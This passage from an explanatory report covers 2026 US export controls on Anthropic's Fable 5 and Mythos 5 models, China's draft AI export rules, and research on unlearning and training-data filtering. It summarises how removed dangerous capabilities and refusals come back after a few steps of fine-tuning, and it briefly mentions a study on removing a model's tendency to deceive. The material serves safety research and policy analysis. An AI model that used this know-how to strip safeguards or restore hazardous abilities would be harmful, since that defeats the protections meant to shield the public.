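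Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he exempted Mythos 5 for a list of organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

| Period | Licence for foreign users | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
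|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Not needed | The public | A small group of Glasswing members |
| 12–26 June | Needed for both models | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | Needed, except at organizations cleared for Mythos 5 | No customers | US organizations on the government's list |
| From 1 July | Not needed | The public | The same organizations, with others to follow |

For four days, the government let some customers use the stronger model while nobody could buy the weaker one. Under the 1990s rules, by contrast, the weaker product was easier to export. In June, officials were judging users more than products, and they could vet a list of named organizations far more easily than the general public.

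Some observers suspected that the order was meant to punish Anthropic for refusing to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company. But on 26 June OpenAI also restricted a new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. It did so at the government's request, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials were therefore worried about more than one company, although they used export law only against Anthropic.

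### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic made one change to the product before the government withdrew the order. It trained a classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report, though this also meant blocking harmless requests more often. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Since the old safeguards, in place on 12 June, received the same assessment, the new classifier probably doesn't explain by itself why the order ended.

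According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June based the withdrawal of the licence requirement on Anthropic's agreement to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. The department can bring the requirement back if Anthropic fails to do these things or if circumstances change.

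Anthropic's own list, published the same day, has more detail. Before broadly releasing a model that advances the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, the company will let government testers try the model and its safeguards. It will tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks, give them computing power for testing and research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Some of this work had begun nearly two years earlier, so Anthropic conceded less than the long list suggests.

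This only partly resembles the 40-bit bargain of 1992. Fable 5 came back with tighter limits, but the new classifier applied to Americans as well as foreigners, so Anthropic did not create a separate export version. Lutnick also lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5, the version without Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. That order no longer prevented Anthropic from offering its full model to customers abroad, though the company said it would keep coordinating with the government as it added partners.

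A closer precedent is the late 1996 arrangement that let companies export 56-bit software in return for key-recovery plans. In both cases, companies got permission largely by promising future cooperation. But the 1996 terms were open to any manufacturer, while the June terms came out of talks with a single company. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called the June outcome a settlement negotiated through private letters, with no published standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government.

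The 1992 agreement included a simple test for whether a product qualified. AI companies today have no such test for how serious a jailbreak must be before the government intervenes. Anthropic has started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if other models could do the same. The companies intend the scale mainly to guide their own responses, and it doesn't bind the government.

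On 3 August, five senators sent a letter giving the administration 30 days to set out its criteria for imposing and lifting restrictions (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They also asked what law allowed officials to demand changes to a model while raising the possibility of export controls if the company refused. Such an arrangement would be much like the old bargain, except that officials would negotiate it privately for each model.

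### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a notice requiring one company to get a licence for certain exports, which takes effect without public rule-making. The department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, they usually concern specific buyers, and a letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

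Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department had never used that power. The second was a rule about exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for that fear, but found no precedent for using the rule against every foreigner regardless of country. The rule's concern with military intelligence does not seem to justify blocking ordinary users in countries such as Canada from using Fable 5.

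Both grounds also require an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might claim to control: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. Under hosted access they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would not affect ordinary users. But it would affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some the company needed to fix its safeguards, because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

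The argument for controlling a model's answers starts from the legal definition of technology, which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Code for a cyberattack might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter imposed the licence requirement on the models without mentioning individual answers or specifying which controlled items those answers would help anyone make.

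The order cut off access, which is where the legal case is weakest. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied widely on those opinions, and Mayer Brown noted on 30 June 2026 that they were still on the bureau's website. In 2016 BIS added that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release of it. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but learns nothing directly about the model's weights.

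The government's best reply is probably that a foreign company doesn't need the weights if it can copy the model from its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed export rule covers source code but excludes object code, the compiled form that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. It argues that access to a model likewise shouldn't count as a controlled release just because distillation is possible.

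This seems right as a reading of the rules but is less reassuring as policy. If distillation works well, a law that doesn't cover access leaves a large gap. But that would be a reason for Congress to change the law, and the House of Representatives had already voted to do so.

### The bill, the lawsuit and the chip rule

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote access. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of a controlled item located elsewhere, if the Secretary decides that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill then went to the Senate Banking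 Committee, where PolicySoup's tracking page, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, still listed it in August.

Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read the bill as a sign that the department lacked this power in June. The bill is good evidence of that but not conclusive, since legislators also pass bills to settle doubts. When two senators introduced their version in December 2025, they said only that the existing Act "does not explicitly address" remote access, according to the Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

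The bill would not have solved Anthropic's practical problem either, because it concerns foreign persons, and a provider facing an order as broad as the one in June would still have needed to know every user's nationality. But the bill would give the department clearer authority to write a narrower rule, such as one limited to companies from particular countries.

A lawsuit might have settled what the present law means, but it ended before the judge ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order went beyond what the statute allows. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the company's lawyers. When Lutnick announced the order's withdrawal,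 he wrote that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. His wording implies that the law had required one before.

The United States had once planned a more conventional control, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule mostly covered chips, but it also added the weights of certain AI models to the list of controlled technologies, under the code 4E091. It treated weights much as the government had treated encryption software, as something a company might send abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and nobody ever did. BIS formally removed the entry for weights on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.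 With no general rule for models, the department may have to keep relying on private letters to individual companies, as Just Security had predicted in June.

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued that day, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also deals with remote use, but unlike Lutnick's letter, it does so by controlling the chips. A company now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such customers later.

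This rule is much easier to enforce than the June order. Chips are physical objects, few customers rent computing power on that scale, and a data centre can find out where a large corporate customer has its headquarters. But the rule targets companies that train or run advanced models on rented chips, so it would not stop a foreigner from opening an account and asking Fable 5 questions.

### China's draft controls the copy, not the access

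On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, summarizes an explanation of the draft by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The explanation gives three thresholds for large models: more than 10^26 computing operations in training, more than two trillion parameters, or abilities among the top ten in the world.

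China would ban the export of models of any size trained on what it classes as "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". It would also ban the export of AI agents built mainly for defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work.

A Chinese company could still let foreigners use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft applies when the company deploys the model itself abroad. China would therefore control the movement of copies, which Lutnick's order didn't need to address, without restricting the remote use that his order shut down. This approach is close to the position BIS took in its three advisory opinions.

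A company that hosts its model in China keeps the weights, can cut off foreign customers at any time, and still earns money from abroad. But hosting does little to stop foreigners from using the model for an attack, and it leaves the model open to distillation. This approach suits a government that mainly wants to keep its technology at home, but Lutnick said he was worried about what foreign intelligence services might do with the models.

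Companies must register before they export a listed technology. According to the same account, by late October DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas. The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November.

### What a government can enforce

Critics of the June order doubted that a government could control software at all. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), pointed out that earlier attempts to restrict software, such as the 1990s encryption controls, had generally failed.

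A hosted model is easier to confine to one country's users than PGP was. PGP spread around the world because one copy on the internet was enough, but Fable 5's customers never receive a copy. Access can be cut off at the servers, which is how the government withdrew a product worldwide in one evening on 12 June.

A provider can restrict a model to organizations it has checked, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, and the exemption of 26 June worked the same way. It can also roughly block countries by internet address and payment details, though users can disguise their addresses and borrow someone else's payment details. Excluding people by nationality is harder, because neither addresses nor payment details reveal it. The June order covered a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle but not an American on holiday in Paris, and Anthropic would have misjudged both from their connections.

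With enough notice, a provider could demand identity documents, as banks do. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, but it didn't rule out building one. Every user would have to submit a passport or similar document, including the Americans for whom the government wanted to keep the model, and some people would still get in through a colleague's account. A determined foreign government might steal the weights instead. Identity checks would probably keep out most ordinary foreign users and delay the rest, roughly as the encryption controls did, but the provider could also close an account once it noticed misuse.

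A government can act on open weights only before they are published. It can forbid the release, require registration as China does, or press the developer to remove an ability first. US export regulations partly reflect this by exempting software that is already widely circulated.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is well over the size threshold in the Chinese draft, but Moonshot published the weights while the ministries were still taking comments. No final list can bring back the copies already downloaded. Running a model of that size takes a lot of expensive hardware, so chip controls can still make it harder for some foreigners to use. But they can't stop anyone from keeping the file until hardware gets cheaper, or from retraining the model on rented machines in a country the chip rules don't cover.

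## Does a capability removed after training come back?

In most published tests, the removed capability comes back, often within a few dozen steps of retraining. Some methods from 2026 have held up better, but only against the few attacks their inventors tried, on fairly small models.

Developers often discover a dangerous ability only when they test the finished model. Retraining without the relevant material would be very expensive, so they want to remove only that ability from the model they have. If the weights will be public, the removal also has to survive whatever people do to their own copies. Unlearning is meant to achieve this, which refusal training can't do because it leaves the ability in the weights.

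### What would count as success

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, define success with two conditions. Let θ0 be the weights of the original model and θ the weights after the removal. Then

damage(θ; θ0) ≤ ε

max M_f(cast(a(θ))) ≤ τ, over every attack a in A(B) and every form of question f in F

The first condition requires that the harm to skills the developer wants to keep not exceed ε. In the second, A(B) is the set of all attacks within a budget B, and a(θ) is the model after attack a. M_f is the model's score on the removed skill when tested with questions of form f. "Cast" means rounding the weights to the precision at which people run the model. The score must therefore stay at or below τ even after the best attack within the budget and with the most revealing form of question.

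The budget is there because no removal can be permanent against an attacker with unlimited money, who could train a new model from scratch. A developer can only try to make restoration expensive.

Proud and Fram tested existing methods on public models with between 67 million and 8 billion parameters. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, including geography facts, invented facts about film directors, and programming in Perl. In the Perl tests, a model's success rates in two other languages, Python and Bash, each had to fall by less than 10 percentage points. No method met all the requirements.

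### Facts the model wouldn't state

Two of the edited models refused all 159 geography questions in the test, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" Proud and Fram then had a much smaller model suggest answers, and checked which one the edited models rated most likely to be right. When the correct answer was among the suggestions, the edited models picked it 90.8 per cent of the time, compared with 96.2 per cent for the original model.

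This shows that the facts were still in the weights, but an attacker would have gained nothing from this trick. Over all 159 questions, the edited models found the right answer 83.7 per cent of the time, while the small model's most common suggestion was right 85.2 per cent of the time.

The same thing happened with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a 2024 method that scrambles a model's internal representation of an unwanted subject. After the deepest edits, the models ranked the correct completion of a sentence first only 47 to 60 per cent of the time. Yet when Proud and Fram compared how strongly the models answered "yes" to each candidate, the true answer scored highest for every fact. All 24 versions of the edit also damaged other abilities more than the limits allowed.

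A model that can only recognize an answer is less useful to most attackers than one that can produce it. Someone who wants instructions for making a toxin can't get far by giving the model lists of guesses to check. But a model that can still recognize the answer has knowledge that retraining could make usable again.

### Sudden collapses and quick recoveries

Removing a skill caused different problems. A language model processes text in successive stages called layers, and the main model in the Perl tests had 36. Proud and Fram first applied RMU to all 36 at once. In the run they measured most closely, the model initially solved 93.9 per cent of the Perl problems. Its score fell slowly for more than 360 training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, then dropped from 45.5 to 11.4 per cent in six steps.

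A developer would find it hard to stop such an edit at the right moment. Proud and Fram tried to do so in five new runs, and in three of them the model's Bash skills declined too much before its Perl skills had fallen far enough. They then added Bash to the material the edit was meant to protect, but the same thing happened in all five further runs.

Editing a single layer reduced Perl performance gradually, and all five runs reached a point where the model had lost enough of it but kept its other skills. Wider edits reached that point in at most two of five runs. The required loss was only 56 per cent of the original Perl performance, so even the successful edits left a model that could write some working Perl.

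Retraining on eight examples then defeated all five narrow edits, restoring at least half of the performance each model had lost. Eight examples are far too few to teach a model a programming language, so most of the skill must still have been in the weights.

Proud and Fram tested whether the edits failed because they were poorly targeted. They tried four methods that first locate the parts of a model that hold a particular fact or concept, then change only those parts. None clearly beat the untargeted edits. One lowered accuracy on film facts from 90 per cent to between 66 and 70 before it began to damage neighbouring facts. Models edited with another method resisted restoration, but so did several models that received the same kind of edit on randomly chosen features.

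### What later tests did to the methods of 2024

Other defences have failed too. In 2024, several groups published methods that they said would remove dangerous knowledge or make a model resist harmful retraining. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) retested ten earlier defences, nearly all of them applied after training. It used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. The table gives the average number of retraining steps that the fastest attack needed to raise the score above 60 per cent.

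| Method | Score after removal | Steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9% | 23 |
| Circuit breakers | 25.1% | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 40 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 |
| No removal | 48.2% | 10 |

The result is more credible because Rosati helped invent RepNoise. TAR, which trains the model against simulated attacks, lasted longest, but 66 steps is still very few.

The bottom row calls for some caution because ten steps also raised the score of a model that had lost nothing from 48.2 per cent to above 60, so the retraining taught new material as well as bringing back the old. A better test is to retrain the model on some of the removed facts and then question it on others that the first group doesn't help it answer. If its score on those rises, the knowledge was still in the model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites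 a 2024 study of this kind in which more than 88 per cent of the removed ability returned.

Retraining on unrelated material gives even clearer evidence. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had removed. Since those examples could not have taught the model anything about weapons, RMU must have left the knowledge in place and blocked access to it.

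*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to the International AI Safety Report, says that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, and calls the safeguards for open-weight models immature. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), nearly all of the lost performance on WMDP-Bio came back after 200 steps, and neither the new unlearning method nor the older ones prevented this.

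Inventors of these defences often report much better figures. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found that papers proposing a defence commonly claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best survived only several hundred steps. Outsiders are looking for an attack that works, while an inventor who has tried a few standard ones has little reason to keep looking.

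Making a model resistant to tampering can also make it less capable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured the general knowledge of a TAR model before any attack. It scored about 18 per cent on a test where the undefended model scored about 45. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Few of the people who wanted open weights would be satisfied with a model that had lost so much.

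### Methods that held up better

Xiao and colleagues have the strongest result on the other side. They began by asking why unlearning is so easy to reverse. Inside a model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers. Over many texts, these lists vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along the rest. Xiao and colleagues found that existing methods mostly change the model along the few high-variance directions, and that retraining repairs those first. Using a simplified model of training, they derived

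share recovered along direction k ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

Here σ_k² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If one direction has a hundredth of the variance of another, recovering the same share along it takes a hundred times as many steps.

They therefore designed a method that leaves out the high-variance directions when calculating what to change, and combined it with two earlier techniques. The attack retrained the model on four fifths of the removed material and tested it on the remaining fifth.

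| Test and method | Original score | After removal | After retraining | General knowledge (65.1% originally) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| Biology, new combination | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |
| Hacking, RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| Hacking, new combination | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

On biology, the score after retraining was close to guessing, and the model's general knowledge was almost intact. If that held under every attack, the method would nearly meet Proud and Fram's criterion, but the main results cover only one kind of attack. They also depend on how many directions the method leaves out, and with a different number the biology score went back up to 36.7 per cent. Proud and Fram did not test this method, so nobody has yet put it through the checks that the other methods failed, such as asking for the same fact in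 a different form.

Other recent work suggests that how a developer removes something affects how easily it returns. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how the training procedure updates the weights during removal. After retraining on a tenth of the removed material, models edited this way recovered less of it than conventionally edited ones under every unlearning objective tested. The best came close to a model never trained on the material.

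*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes the more thorough remedy of training a new model to imitate the edited one. The new model learns the edited model's behavior but, according to the paper, not its hidden ability. The developer has to pay for another round of training, which removes much of the convenience of removing an ability after training.

*DETER* (2026) reports that suppressing the learning of a subject during a model's initial training made the subject substantially harder to teach back than either data filtering or later unlearning did. The experiment used medical research papers as the stand-in subject. The result is promising for developers who know in advance what they want to exclude, but it doesn't help those who discover the problem in a finished model.

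### Restoration cost and key length

Before anyone attacked its weakened cipher, IBM could state that breaking it would take at most 2^40 trials. A flaw in a cipher can greatly reduce the work required, as it did with A5/2, but as long as nobody finds one, an attacker needs roughly that many trials.

There are too many ways to retrain a model to test them all. Suppose C is the lowest cost at which anyone could restore a removed ability. If researchers restore it at a cost of c, this shows that C ≤ c. If they spend b and fail, they have learned only that their own attack doesn't work at cost b, and another attack might work for less. In terms of Proud and Fram's criterion, a test can cover only a few of the attacks in A(B), so it can prove that a removal has failed but not that it has succeeded.

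Rosati and colleagues' figures show that a failed attack can wrongly suggest that TAR works. Under one version of their attack, 510 steps of retraining raised the model's score only from 29.0 to 30.7 per cent. Another version raised the same model's score above 60 per cent in 66 steps.

The number of examples used in the attack can matter just as much. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes removing a tendency to deceive, which is a behaviour rather than a capability, but the same logic applies. One version of the edited model showed deception in about 2 to 3 per cent of answers after retraining on ten examples, and in 88.3 per cent after retraining on 25.

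A defence can also work against one kind of attack and fail against another. Proud and Fram trained three models to keep refusing even after an attacker removed the part of their internal activity associated with refusal. The models still refused at least 88.8 per cent of the time under that attack, but eight steps of fine-tuning, the smallest amount the researchers measured, removed the refusals from all three.

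Even rounding can make a restoration look like a failure. Developers usually release a model with less precise numbers than they used to train it, and this rounding can wipe out small changes. In Proud and Fram's gentlest attack on a Perl edit, 82 per cent of the recovered performance disappeared when they ran the model at the lower precision. Nearly all of it remained after stronger attacks, so rounding offers no real protection, but a researcher who tries only a gentle attack may conclude that the skill is gone.

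Proving that a model's weights contain no information about the removed material does not prove a lower limit on the retraining needed to restore the ability, though it seems the most natural approach. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs examples in which the weights contain no such information and a single training step still restores the ability. Any guarantee would also have to account for how the attacker's training proceeds. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) offers a formal measure of how long relearning takes, but its mathematical bounds assume that training is like rolling down into a single smooth bowl, which is too simple for real language models.

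Rosati and colleagues found a way to slow retraining by as much as they liked, provided the attacker doesn't adapt. They also proved that an informed attacker can undo this protection, and a broad class of similar methods, by making the model larger. If the defender strengthens the protection by a factor α, an attacker who makes the model k times as large faces a factor of only α^(1/k).

Lengthening an encryption key adds far more work for the attacker than for the defender, but here the attacker has the advantage. In an experiment on a small model, Rosati and colleagues set α to 100,000, then a million, then 10 million. The attacker needed a model about 4, 6 and 10 times as large, respectively. With α at 10 million, each training step took less than three times as long as before. The researchers concluded that such methods could prevent accidents and deter people with little skill or money,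 but not a government that wanted a weapon.

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) takes a related approach, releasing weights that run normally but are slow to retrain. Even the best attack tested left the locked model worse at the new task than an unlocked one. But the paper gives only an upper bound on the attacker's extra work, so it too leaves open how little work a better attack could require.

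Studies have no agreed unit for measuring the effort of restoring a capability. They variously count examples, training steps or words of text, and a step on one model may take far more computing than a step on another. Blaze and colleagues could estimate the price of breaking a 40-bit key because every trial was much like any other. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether finding suitable training material would delay an attacker for longer than the computing. Perl examples are free on the internet, but good examples of work on dangerous pathogens may be hard to find.

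### Small models and harmless subjects

Most of this evidence comes from models with about 8 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro is several hundred times as large, and researchers have not published comparable removal experiments at that size. A larger model needs more hardware to retrain, which would raise the cost of restoring a capability, but it may also learn more from each example, which would reduce that cost.

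The little evidence on whether model size matters concerns refusals. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters and got every one to comply with harmful requests while keeping most of its general ability. They also tested two larger models, using a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model complies. After retraining, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion version, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for a smaller Llama model. The larger models were no better at keeping their refusals, but size might matter for a removed capability.

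The stand-in subjects are probably a better guide to hacking than to biological weapons. Perl overlaps heavily with Python and Bash, as exploiting software flaws does with ordinary programming, so in both cases it is hard to remove one skill without hurting the other. Making a biological weapon takes a long series of practical steps, and neither geography questions nor a multiple-choice biology test measures whether a model can guide someone through them. A model that regains its test score may therefore not have regained that ability. Proud and Fram suggest that breaking the links between steps might be more selective than erasing individual facts, but they have not tried it yet.

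A capable model may also recover removed knowledge by reasoning. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), researchers removed knowledge of 20 well-known algorithms from three small models. Afterwards, on average, 90 to 96 per cent of the models' answers revealed no knowledge of the missing algorithm. At least one model still came up with 11 of the 20 without hints. Some of those successes may have come from traces that the removal had missed. But if reasoning explains even a few of them, removal will become less effective as models get better at reasoning, at least for skills that follow from general principles. It should remain more useful for facts that nobody could deduce, such as the result of an unpublished experiment.

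Proud and Fram work at Reflection, an AI developer. A company that wants to publish weights would benefit from a removal method that works, so their finding that none does runs against that interest. Their claim that open-weight models are not yet capable enough for removal to be critical deserves more scepticism, because it suits a developer and is hard to reconcile with Kimi K3.1 Pro's success at writing exploits. They also describe several of their experiments as exploratory, and many of the methods they tested were originally designed to protect privacy, not to withstand a determined attacker.

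Removing a capability after training may still be useful when the developer keeps the weights. A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model could bring the capability back, deliberately or by accident. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* notes that the developer can then apply the same removal again with little compute.

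## Does leaving material out of training last better?

Leaving material out of training lasts better in most published comparisons. Filtered models have resisted retraining for several times as long as models that developers edited after training, and for more than ten times as long in one large experiment. But the computing needed to undo a filter can cost less than $100, so the protection depends mainly on how hard it is to obtain the missing material. Filtering also works better for facts than for skills such as hacking.

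A model edited after training usually still contains what it learned, but if the material was filtered out of the training data, an attacker has to find text that covers it and teach the model from scratch.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) retrained two kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles: models whose training data had been filtered to remove a subject, and models edited after training to suppress it. Circuit breaking, an editing method that scrambles a model's internal activity on the subject, quickly stopped working. The filtered models showed no more knowledge of the subject than before.

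### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on the full dataset. For the others, they first removed biology documents that might be relevant to weapons.

The full filter had two stages. A program searched each document for terms from a list that an AI model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92 per cent of the documents searched contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then checked the rest and selected which to remove. It used 0.83 per cent of the computing needed to train the main model.

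The stricter version skipped the second stage and dropped every document with two listed terms. That removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final phase. The milder version filtered the main phase in the same way but used both stages in the final phase, where it removed 5 per cent. The researchers saw no loss from either version on tests of other academic subjects, common sense or reading comprehension.

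It was harder to measure what the filtered models knew about the removed subject. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, well above random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version that does not show the model the choices, on which the filtered models did no better than chance.

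The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, with up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Circuit breaking did better than filtering against only one kind of attack, which directly altered the model's internal activity. That attack worked on the multiple-choice questions but not on the version without answer choices, so the researchers suspected it had only made the models better at guessing.

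They also tried adding false information about the subject to the training data, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores.

### What it costs to undo a filter

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of retraining could probably run thousands. Their attack used 305 million tokens, only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one such run costs about $50. They treat the filter as reversed by the end of the run, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say only that the models resisted up to that point.

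Collecting the text may cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP documents and test questions, which are fairly harmless stand-ins, cost over $200,000 to produce. But nobody knows how good the material has to be for retraining to work, so researchers haven't yet measured how big an obstacle this is.

Leaving material out of training gives little lasting protection when the material is public. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text, leaving out proteins from viruses. This made the larger models clearly worse at predictions about viral proteins but had little effect on their predictions about other proteins. Retraining on the omitted sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. The study tested the models'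 predictions but not whether anyone could use the models to cause harm.

Other studies measure how much text it takes to undo a removal, and their figures vary widely. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from models trained on Wikipedia. *DETER* removed medicine from models trained on web pages. It also tested suppression, which regularly interrupts training to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

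| Subject and model size | Method | Text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, 254 million parameters | Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Biology, 254 million parameters | Strict filtering | 92 million tokens |
| Medicine, 1 billion parameters | Filtering | 0.10 million tokens |
| Medicine, 1 billion parameters | Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| Medicine, 1 billion parameters | Filtering with suppression | 2.09 million tokens |

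In the biology study, filtering lasted seven times as long as unlearning. In the medicine study, adding unlearning to a filter helped little, but adding suppression made the filter last about 20 times as long.

The studies of the medical and biology filters are not directly comparable, though their results make the medical filter look some 900 times weaker. In both, a removal counted as undone once the filtered model could predict text on the subject as well as an unfiltered model. Shilov and colleagues tested their models on Wikipedia articles like those the unfiltered model had trained on, so the filtered model had to learn the biology to catch up. In the medical study, the unfiltered model had trained on web pages but was tested on research papers. A little retraining on research papers teaches a model their style as well as their content, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

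It is also unclear whether filters become harder to undo as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical material token by token instead of dropping whole documents. For their largest models, this slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute. That figure shows how much the filter removed, not how long the loss would last under retraining. Among the protein models, larger ones were harder to restore. In *DETER*, however, the text needed to undo filtering alone stayed at roughly 100,000 tokens from the smallest model to the largest, while the text needed to undo suppression rose fivefold.

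### Giving the model the missing material

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and easy with it. When the prompt included the abstract, both filtered and unfiltered models answered well.

Filtering is therefore weak protection against someone who already has the right document or can connect the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a person could find and read the document without the model's help. This is a good answer for a fact stated in one abstract, but it is less reassuring if a capable model can combine many documents into a plan, which their questions did not test.

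Adding circuit breaking to the filter stopped the models from using the abstracts. But none of the defences, alone or combined, worked when the researchers both retrained the models and supplied the abstracts.

The same weakness could be useful when a provider hosts the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider could run one filtered model for everyone and let only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material.

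### Two versions from one training run

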